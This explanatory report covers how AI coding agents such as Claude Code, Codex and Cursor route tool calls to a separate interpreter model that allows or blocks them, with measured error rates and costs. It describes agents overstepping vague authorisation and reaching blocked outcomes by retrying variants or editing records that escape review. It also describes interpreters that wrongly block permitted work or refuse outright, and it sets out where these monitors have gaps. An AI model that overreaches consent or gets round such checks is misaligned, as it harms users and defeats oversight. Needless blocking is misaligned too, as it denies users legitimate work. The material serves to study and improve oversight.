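# Separating rule interpretation from action in AI agents: the costs and the regress

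## What is separated when the interpreter of a rule is not the one who acts?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and booking flights. Each action it asks that software to perform is a tool call. Agents work under written rules set by the company that built the agent, the employer whose machines it runs on, and users, who add more in the middle of a job. Rules in ordinary language leave cases open, so somebody has to decide whether a tool call falls under them. In the simplest design, the agent decides. The other design gives the decision to a separate party, either a person who clicks "approve" or a second model that reads the proposed action before it runs. Using a second model is now common. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, now does so by default in terminal sessions, according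 to the product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project as branches, some only on their own computer and some on a shared server, and finished branches pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

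Suppose the agent works under the rule "no destructive action without authorisation". Both halves of the rule are ambiguous. Deleting a branch sounds destructive, but it removes little more than a label if the branch's changes are already in the main version of the project. Otherwise, a colleague may lose a week's work. The user's request to "clean up" plausibly authorises deletion, but it is unclear whether that includes the server, branches that other people made, or whatever the agent's pattern counted as old. Anthropic's answer is to block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. That is a sensible interpretation, but a colleague who knew that the team clears the server every Friday might reach the opposite one.

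A rule whose words leave some cases unsettled in this way is open-textured. Such gaps account for many of the failures in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), where Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents on operations tasks such as branch cleanup and collected 143 proposed actions that went beyond what the benchmark's answer key permitted. In 132 of them, the restriction that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned. The benchmark leaves scope vague on purpose, so the proportion is weak evidence about everyday requests, but such gaps have also led to real losses. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the risk to users rarely listing what is off-limits. Its examples include an agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored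 beside it.

### Actor, interpreter and two kinds of error

The actor is the agent that carries out the task and proposes tool calls. The interpreter is a separate model or person that decides whether a rule permits a proposed call. The policy is the set of written rules the interpreter applies.

An interpreter can err by blocking a permitted action (a false block) or by letting a forbidden one through (a miss). The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of forbidden actions it misses. Because these rates have different denominators, most blocks can be mistakes even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose an actor proposes 1,000 calls, 20 of them forbidden. If the interpreter lets 5 of the 20 through, its false negative rate is 25%. If it also blocks 49 of the 980 permitted calls, its false positive rate is only 5%, but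 49 of its 64 blocks are mistakes.

In the branch case, blocking the deletion is a false block if the user meant to include branches on the server, and allowing it is a miss if the user meant only local ones. The interpreter has the same evidence either way, so reading it more carefully can't get both situations right. The interpreter therefore needs a blocking threshold, the probability of a violation above which it stops the action. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden actions but also stops more permitted ones.

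### Writing a rule, reading it and enforcing it

Interpreting a rule is a separate job from writing or enforcing it, and a failure in one job is easily blamed on another. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow this division from American law, where a legislature makes rules, courts apply them to facts, and enforcement follows. They took 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models and asked five other models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. These rules were vaguer than a ban on deletion (one required "caution and conservative judgment"), but every model saw the same wording, so the disagreement came from how the models interpreted it.

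More explicit requests leave the interpreter less to decide. Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request, specifying details such as the permitted environment, owner and software component, then had nine models, in ten settings, judge the same recorded actions again. The share of forbidden actions the models missed fell from 58% to 9%, and the share of permitted actions they wrongly blocked fell from 25% to 9%. However, the statements were derived from the answer key, and a user who types four words about old branches will not supply anything as complete.

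Mechanical enforcement is at the other end. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the computer blocks certain operations. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, limits which files the agent can modify and whether its commands can use the network. Checking whether a file is inside a permitted folder takes no judgement, so no argument can change the result. But a sandbox is crude. It can stop all deletions on the server or none of them, but it cannot stop only the unauthorised ones.

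Claude Code offers both kinds of control. If a user types "wait until I review before deploying", the interpreter treats the sentence as grounds for blocking a deployment, and the block remains even if the actor concludes that the condition has been met. But the software condenses long conversations, and the sentence can be lost, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule when users need a hard guarantee. A deny rule blocks any command that matches a pattern. Hard controls can fail even when nobody misreads a rule. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, records a case in which Google's Gemini CLI displayed fourteen deny rules as active but did not stop the agent from deleting a local branch twice.

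### Why an actor might read its own rules badly

The case for separating interpretation from action rests on a conflict of interest. Developers train and instruct an actor to finish what the user asked for. An actor that reads "authorisation" generously will finish more tasks than one that reads it strictly, so any limit it places on itself works against what its training rewarded. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work on Codex at OpenAI, describes the result as pressure "to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". The argument doesn't assume malice or a hidden goal, just as the rule against approving one's own expenses doesn't assume that employees are dishonest. The remedy is to let a separate party interpret the rule, one that gains nothing when the task succeeds and whose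 only job is to decide whether the action may run.

Agents tend to act even when an instruction is ambiguous. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches, and varied only the wording of the instruction. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the intended thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several candidates, like "the old one", that figure fell to 8.6%, yet agents still acted in about 60% of runs. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues blame training that rewards completion, which is plausible, but their experiment does not test the cause.

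There is more direct evidence of bias in the judging itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models the same action either as part of their own earlier output or as material from a user in a fresh conversation. Models tended to rate the action as safer when it appeared in their own output. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. Separating the conversation and role may therefore matter more than using a different model. The interpreter can run on the same model as the actor, as it did in one of the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, as long as it sees the action in a fresh conversation and not as its own earlier output.

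When Yang and colleagues reran complete tasks with the scope spelled out, however, the three agents proposed no actions that the answer key put out of bounds in 384 runs. This fits the claim that agents mostly respect stated limits and fill the gaps in favour of completing the task better than it fits the claim that they resist every limit. On that view, a separate interpreter is useful for open-textured rules and adds much less where the policy is already explicit.

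### Four choices in any design

Anyone who builds a separate interpreter must decide which actions to send it, what information to give it, which verdicts it can return and what happens after a refusal.

Sending every action to a separate interpreter would be slow, and most tool calls are as harmless as opening a file. Claude Code lets read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends for review only actions that would otherwise pause for a person's approval, mostly because they cross the sandbox's boundary. The actor still interprets the rules itself for any action that isn't reviewed. A deletion on the server needs the network and would normally be reviewed, but a deletion on the user's own disk might not be.

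The interpreter may also see different evidence from the actor. The actor has the full task context, including the conversation, earlier results and the state of the environment. Much of this helps show what the user meant, but some of it is the actor's own justification for its proposed action, and some is text from files or web pages that an attacker may have planted. Anthropic removes the actor's prose and tool results from what the interpreter reads, while OpenAI includes tool results and visible messages but leaves out hidden reasoning. An interpreter without tool results never sees the list of branches and may be unable to tell whose they are. How consent arrives can also matter. In one incident in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a person had explicitly agreed to a delegated review, but the tool rejected it because the agreement came through another task's output and not directly from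 the user.

An interpreter must be able to return at least "allow" and "block". A third verdict, "ask the user", is often the best answer to the branch request, since one question about whether the branches are local or shared would settle it. But users of Claude Code accept 93% of the prompts they get, and Anthropic reports that over time they stop paying close attention. Designs also differ in whether they give the actor reasons. Codex's interpreter returns a rationale with its verdict, whereas in most Claude Code sessions the actor now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A rationale presumably helps a well-behaved actor find a permitted route, but also helps an actor that persists in trying the blocked action to get around the objection. If the interpreter produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, while Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the actor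 that the timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

After a refusal, the actor can look for a safer route, stop, or hand the matter to the user. In the branches example, a safer route might be to list the fully merged local branches for the user to confirm. Hiding the same deletion in a script would be worse, and OpenAI explicitly instructs the actor not to use workarounds to reach a blocked outcome. Somebody must also decide whether the user can overrule the interpreter. In Codex, the user can approve the exact action for one retry, but the interpreter reviews that retry too and may refuse again. Without a working override, a mistaken block is final, and *Losing and Reclaiming Control* counts three episodes in which clearly authorised actions were blocked with no way forward.

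### Five objections

These choices can soften the objections to a separate interpreter, but they tend to trade one against another:

- Each referred action waits for another judgement, which costs time and money even when the answer is an obvious yes.
- The interpreter may know too little about the task to tell a reasonable action from a reckless one, while the actor has the whole task context.
- An interpreter that bears no cost when work stops will refuse too much, because a false block hurts somebody else and a miss gets it blamed.
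- Capture can defeat the purpose, as the interpreter's readings come to serve the actor, the developer or whichever other party it was meant to judge independently.
- The interpreter's own rules need interpreting, as do any rules for reading those, and an overseer appointed to keep it honest and competent needs an overseer in turn.

A perfect judge would avoid all five problems, but none exists. The useful comparison is between an imperfect separate judge and an actor that interprets its own rules, which knows more about the task but has an interest in a lenient answer.

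## How do working agents divide the two jobs, and how often does the interpreter err?

In 2026, the coding products Claude Code, Codex, and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) put a separate interpreter between the actor and the computer. They differ mainly in which calls they send to the interpreter and how much it can look up before it answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published low error rates. Outside researchers have published much higher ones for the same products, largely because they tested harder requests and counted different things as violations.

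### Claude Code: a fast filter, then a slower look

In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, a tool call passes through as many as four steps:

1. Calls that only read or search run at once, and so do commands that match a narrow permission the user has already granted. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because a Python command can do almost anything.
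2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can inspect such edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. Everything else goes to the interpreter, starting with a fast filter. A model reads the user's messages and the actor's tool calls and answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the call, it runs.
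4. If the filter flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. Only this reasoning stage can actually stop a call.

In the branch example, listing the branches on the server changes nothing, so that call runs immediately. The command that deletes them goes to the filter, and a filter that blocks uncertain cases will probably flag it. The reasoning stage then decides whether "clean up old branches" covers this deletion.

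Anthropic writes most of the policy for that decision, and users and employers can add to it. The interpreter has to judge what a command would do, however the actor packages it, so if the actor writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a hard denial blocks the action whatever the user wants, while a written exception or a user's request for that exact action overrides a soft denial. "Clean up the repo" therefore does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The interpreter is similarly strict about approvals that a user adds later. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "you can force-push" does not authorise one unless the user also names the branch, and one approval normally covers one action.

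Actors can also hand part of a job to helper agents. In the helper's session, the actor's instruction appears where the user's request would normally be, so anything the actor asked for looks to the interpreter as if the user authorised it. Claude Code therefore has the interpreter judge the instruction before the helper starts, then the helper's individual actions, and finally its work when it reports back. If the interpreter objects at the final check, Claude Code only attaches a warning, because the helper has already acted.

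### Codex: review at the edge of the sandbox

In Codex, the actor works without review inside the sandbox. To act outside it, the actor asks for permission, and a separate Codex agent decides. According to Trębacz and colleagues, this reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. At launch in April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It can run read-only checks when it lacks context, but it rarely does, according to OpenAI's documentation.

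Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so the actor alone interpreted the rules for about 93% of actions. The reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the actor found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. These ratios depend on how a team configures its sandbox, so another company's could be quite different.

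### Cursor: an interpreter that can open files

Cursor's interpreter also handles only a small share of actions, because allowlists and a sandbox cover many commands. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe it as a small model that can open, search and list files in the workspace before it answers. In their example, a command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script tidies a folder or wipes a database, so the interpreter has to read the file. Claude Code's interpreter can judge a script the actor wrote earlier in the session, since the text appears in a tool call. A script already on the disk is harder to judge, because Anthropic withholds tool results from the interpreter.

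Gomes and McPeak tested the interpreter on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of internal sessions, plus synthetic cases of serious harm. They ran cases repeatedly, and if the interpreter allowed the same action six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that the policy or prompt was underspecified and tightened it. When they changed the policy's categories of behaviour, they also had to relabel the test cases, because the old labels reflected an outdated idea of a violation. An interpreter's error rate therefore depends on the version of the rules and on how someone reads them.

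### When refusals pile up

In all three products, a refusal goes back to the actor, which can try something else without involving the user. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and users cannot change either limit. It then asks the user to approve actions manually, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Codex interrupts the actor's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. Gomes and McPeak mention no numerical limit for Cursor.

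Independent mistakes would almost never trigger these limits. At the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic reports for ordinary traffic, the chance of false blocks on three given permitted calls in a row is about one in 16 million, and twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 permitted calls on average. Three refusals in a row therefore suggest a persistent cause. In its March article, Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an actor that keeps pushing towards an outcome the user would not want. According to its current documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the interpreter lacks context about the user's infrastructure. The number of blocks doesn't show which of these is the cause, which is a good reason to bring in a person.

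That only works if a person is there. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the actor now keeps working. It can then propose variants of the action, each of which the interpreter might wrongly allow. If every variant had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed about 60% of the time. This is only a rough guide because verdicts on similar actions are probably correlated, but a miss rate per action understates the risk from an actor that keeps trying.

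### What the companies measured

Anthropic measured false blocks and misses on different data. For false blocks, it used 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The fast filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and adding the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%. For misses, it used 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. On these, adding the reasoning stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

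The rise follows from the design. The reasoning stage reviews only calls the filter has flagged, so it can release calls but never block additional ones. The published rates imply that it releases about 95% of the permitted calls the filter flags and about 11% of the forbidden ones. If one call in a thousand is forbidden, then among 10,000 calls the reasoning stage prevents roughly 800 false blocks and lets through about one more forbidden call. That looks acceptable for ordinary programming, but not where a single forbidden call can erase a production database.

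In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the interpreter recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good. This is a concern for the design, because a separate interpreter is supposed to correct the actor when it reads consent too generously.

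The 17% is also a rough estimate. Nine misses among 52 actions are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%, and the collection leaves out violations that nobody noticed. In Anthropic's third test, the full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised. The interpreter did worse on the real cases, even though nobody had designed them to deceive it.

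OpenAI's miss rates come from synthetic cases. The Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of the cases in which an actor overstepped while trying to help, such as by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It missed 0.7% of cases in three categories of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the actor reads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises that rate to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, some of the misses are disagreements about the policy.

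On real traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. This figure measures convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues compared its verdicts with requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% estimates the false positive rate only if those users were right to approve them.

Cursor's interpreter blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption of the user. These figures can't be converted into error rates, because Gomes and McPeak do not report how many of the blocks were correct or how many forbidden actions got through. Cursor's block rate is about four times that of Codex, but the two rates don't show which interpreter is stricter, because each product sends its interpreter a different selection of actions.

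Later results from Anthropic are better than the 17%, although none repeats the original measurement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the interpreter, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

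Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and whose harm was on the level of damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work, so the interpreter may not account for the whole difference.

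A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how hard it can be to separate the interpreter's contribution from the actor's. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without an interpreter, so the interpreter had almost nothing to catch. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a rate of 19.03% without its reviewer and 5.83% with it. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

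### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave it unclear exactly what the user has permitted. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how specific the wording is, how many targets it could cover, and how much damage a mistake would do. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the agent must not cancel another job for the same ticket with an almost identical name. An answer key lists the permitted targets for each request.

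Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 forbidden actions (81.0%). But 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never went to the interpreter. The interpreter judged the other 160, letting through 64 of the 91 forbidden actions (70.3%) and blocking 22 of the 69 permitted ones (31.9%).

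The interpreter blocked 30% of the forbidden actions it judged and 32% of the permitted ones, so on these requests a block gave practically no information about whether the action was allowed. When the targets were in production or otherwise shared, the interpreter became more cautious but not much better at telling permitted targets from forbidden ones. Its false positive rate across all actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

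Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no checks. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks. Most of the improvement came from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. Ji and colleagues credit the interpreter with blocking unauthorised restarts, but they count only one correctly blocked restart. One block can't account for five extra successes, and each request ran only once in each mode, so chance is a likely explanation for much of the gain.

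### Why 81% does not contradict 17%

Ji and colleagues rightly warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's. The software never referred 36.8% of actions to the interpreter, and those actions account for 51 of the 115 misses, so even a perfect interpreter would have left a miss rate of 36%.

Those edits happened because the test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the actor couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead, and auto mode lets such edits run. In a typical software project, an edit inside the folder changes source code that a programmer can restore. In a project that controls servers through configuration files, the edit itself may be the dangerous operation. The exemption is reasonable for the work Anthropic had in mind, but it can let dangerous edits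 through in other projects. The exemption remains in the current documentation, except for certain protected files.

The requests also differed. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work, where most permitted actions are clearly permitted. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with names that differ by a letter or a number, so both kinds of error should be much more common there.

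The benchmark's definition of a forbidden action is also open to question. Ji and colleagues say the answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. But in the broadest requests they dropped the word "my", so the user asks about "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets, while the answer key still permits only the user's own jobs. A careful human could read such a request as including other people's jobs. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding, from the same benchmark, that most of the restrictions agents broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Anthropic's 52 cases had a firmer basis, since a person had refused or flagged the action in each one.

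The result is still a problem for Anthropic, which presents "clean up old branches" as a case that auto mode would block. In AmPermBench's branch tasks, where every action was a shell command and reached the interpreter, the interpreter let through 17 of 22 forbidden actions. Ji and colleagues observed that it tended to stop commands that deleted several branches at once and to allow a command that deleted exactly one branch belonging to somebody else. An interpreter that reacts to the size of a deletion will catch the case in Anthropic's article, where the actor deleted everything that matched a pattern, but miss the deletion of one person's branch.

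### Later versions and re-tests

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, the coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The table compares their results with those of Ji and colleagues, counting only actions that an interpreter judged. A useful interpreter should block a much larger share of the forbidden actions than of the permitted ones.

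| Product and test | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, April (Ji and colleagues) | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Claude Code, November (Yang and colleagues) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex, November (Yang and colleagues) | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code, November (Yang and colleagues) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

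Only Claude Code in November blocked forbidden actions more often than permitted ones, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. Claude Code's interpreter missed 54% of forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The counts are small, and the verdicts changed on repeat runs. Claude Code's interpreter initially missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, but when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

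Differences between the actors mattered too. Claude Code's actor proposed 24 forbidden actions and Codex's proposed 84. Of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 13 produced a forbidden change, compared with 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. If a user sees fewer accidents after an upgrade, the reason may be a better actor.

The 93% for Codex needs careful interpretation. Codex normally runs commands inside the sandbox without review, but Yang and colleagues configured it to refer them to its reviewer. The reviewer rates how far the user authorised an action separately from how much damage it could do, and it does not always block an action with a low authorisation rating. When the request spelled out the permitted scope, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, mostly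 citing limited or reversible effects. OpenAI built the reviewer mainly to prevent serious harm, and by that standard some of these approvals may be acceptable. A user who wants "only my own jobs" to hold however small the damage would consider them all failures.

Yang and colleagues also found false blocks outside ambiguous requests, in simulated banking and Slack tasks that contained planted attacks. Claude Code's interpreter blocked about 12% of the permitted actions in these tasks, Qwen Code's about 13% and Codex's 0.7%. Claude Code's rate is about thirty times the 0.4% that Anthropic measured. One plausible reason is that auto mode by default treats little beyond the current project as trusted, which suits programming better than paying bills.

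A more capable interpreter did not solve the problem. In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, but Yang and colleagues saw no such gain on AmPermBench's forbidden actions. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 when they gave Codex a stronger reviewer, and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's interpreter, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 because the model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False blocks on the banking and Slack tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

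The statements of scope that Yang and colleagues added to the requests helped far more. With them, Claude Code's interpreter missed 8% of the recorded forbidden actions instead of 67%, Codex's missed 20% to 26% instead of 92%, and Qwen Code's missed 20% instead of 80%. The false positive rates fell to 2% or 3%. But low error rates under such complete statements may be a poor guide to error rates on everyday requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt declared what the user had consented to, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the declaration was removed.

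The developer can also make the policy more explicit without involving the user. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this on 2,643 synthetic tool calls with a policy of 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples that mark each rule's boundary increased the share of violations caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models available for the comparison, and reduced false positives on 21. One model, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while its unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. The gains mostly held on 16 scenarios that Beno wrote after the initial studies. Such examples can define what counts as a destructive command, but an interpreter can't use them to work out whose branches the user meant.

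## How much time, money and throughput does a separate interpreter cost?

The actor has to wait for the interpreter's verdict, and computing it costs money. An interpreter that serves many actors can also handle only a limited number of requests at once. Delay, expense and limited capacity have different remedies, so it helps to estimate each separately.

### Average delay per action

Suppose the actor refers a share *r* of its actions to an interpreter with two stages. Every referred action goes through a fast stage, which takes *t1* seconds and flags a share *f* of what it sees. Flagged actions then go through a slow stage, which takes another *t2* seconds. Averaged over everything the actor does, the added delay per action is

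*r* × (*t1* + *f* × *t2*)

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer judged 720 of 10,000 actions, so *r* is 0.072. Claude Code's fast filter flagged 8.5% of permitted calls, and because forbidden calls are rare in ordinary work, 0.085 is a reasonable estimate of *f*. If we assume that the fast stage takes 0.3 seconds and the slow stage takes 4, the average delay per action is 0.072 × (0.3 + 0.085 × 4), or 0.046 seconds. Slow review of every action would add 4 seconds per action, about 87 times as much. Most of the saving comes from referring fewer actions, which would by itself cut the average delay from 4 seconds to 0.29.

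The two shares come from different products, so 0.046 seconds is not an estimate for either product. If a product referred only its riskiest actions, its filter would probably flag more than 8.5% of them. But even if the filter flagged half, the average delay would be only 0.17 seconds.

The delays are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Out of 1,000 actions, 928 would not wait at all, 66 would wait 0.3 seconds and six would wait 4.3 seconds. The total wait would be 46 seconds, compared with more than an hour if the slow stage reviewed every action.

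### Why measured delays range from milliseconds to minutes

Published measurements differ by several orders of magnitude, largely because the interpreters produce very different amounts of text. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a one-word verdict takes much less time than an explanation.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to read a policy and a web agent's actions and answer only whether the actions violate the policy. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a model of about the same size that reasons briefly, chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse, and then writes down its reason.

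Two other systems do far more work. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a large model, GPT 5.4, to oversee customer-service agents. Each time the customer writes, this interpreter locates every open request in a flowchart of the company's procedures and gives the actor its next step. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does most of the interpreting before the task begins. A model reads the user's request and the documentation of the available tools, then writes a policy for that one task as code. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the code.

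| System | What the interpreter writes | Added time | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter guard (Wen and colleagues) | One label per action | 0.027 s per action | 2.86 s per action |
| Safety Sentry (Chen and colleagues) | About 78 tokens per action | 1.57 s per action | 3.75 s per action |
| PolicyGuide (Kang and colleagues) | 2,200 to 2,500 tokens per review | About 160 to 200 s per task | 35 to 46 s per task |
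| Sapien, long tasks (Tiffany and colleagues) | A policy in code, mostly before the task | 131 s per task | 548 s per task |

Chen and colleagues' comparison on a single type of graphics processor shows the effect of output length most clearly. Llama Guard 3, a safety model with twice as many parameters as Safety Sentry, took only 0.15 seconds per action because it wrote about three tokens. Safety Sentry took 1.4 seconds longer because it also wrote a reason and, when the verdict was to ask, a question for the user. It writes its decision first, so software could release a permitted action without waiting for the rest. Wen and colleagues ran their guard on a faster processor, which explains part of the remaining gap between that guard and Safety Sentry.

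Tasks took 5.45 to 5.78 times as long with PolicyGuide as without it. The interpreter ran 7.4 to 11.5 times per task, which works out to roughly 20 added seconds per review. PolicyGuard, an earlier interpreter from the same group, reviews only calls that change data. PolicyGuide runs every time the customer writes, because it also supervises the steps before those calls, such as identifying the customer or diagnosing a fault in the right order.

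The time Sapien adds is mostly fixed. On tasks that ran to dozens of steps, writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, while each check against the finished code took less than a millisecond. Total time rose by only 131 seconds, from 548 to 679, because the actor needed fewer steps. Tiffany and colleagues think the policy showed it what sequence to follow. On a second benchmark, where most tasks take no more than five steps, there were few steps to save. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, and average task times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds.

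Safety Sentry could review 94 actions individually in 148 seconds, so writing the policy first makes more sense for a job with hundreds of actions than for a quick errand. It also works less well if nobody can tell at the start what the job involves. When a user asks the actor to do whatever is on a to-do list, Sapien has to write more of the policy after the actor has read the list. In tasks like this, the extra writing took 74 to 196 seconds.

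None of the per-check figures includes the time the actor takes to come up with another action after a block. In Sapien's long tasks, each new attempt took 7.2 to 10.7 seconds, depending on the model, and the software blocked about two calls per task. Wen and colleagues count 0.27 seconds of checking over ten actions and call the overhead negligible, but that total leaves out retries. At 2.86 seconds per action, retries take more time than the checks once the guard blocks more than about 1% of actions. For an interpreter this fast, avoiding false blocks would save more time than speeding up the checks.

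### When a weaker model is slower

A less capable interpreter can be slower as well as less accurate. While building Cursor's interpreter, Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason less were not always faster, because a model that had trouble with the policy or the tool call could spend more time and tokens on it and still give a worse answer. They chose a small model with enough reasoning to decide cleanly.

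Size was not a reliable guide to speed in Wen and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 116 milliseconds per example and was right 64% of the time. Gemma-3-12B, which is 50% larger, took 51 milliseconds and was right 90% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference in speed, which might come from the length of the answers or the software that ran the models. Either way, a team has to time candidate interpreters on its own policy and actions.

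### Caching and working in parallel

Many requests to an interpreter begin with the same long text, such as the policy, and a model provider can cache that text in processed form. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's slow stage takes almost all of its input from the cache, because the fast stage has just processed it. Caching reduces the cost of input but not of output. PolicyGuide drew 86% to 88% of its input from the cache, and its output still accounted for about 70% of the bill.

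Reusing a verdict saves more, because the interpreter doesn't run at all, but the verdict is only reliable if the next case resembles the last one. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a human version of this, in which a user approves a type of action for the rest of the session. That is reasonable for running a project's tests but riskier for deleting branches, since the same approval would cover both an obsolete branch and one that holds a colleague's week of work.

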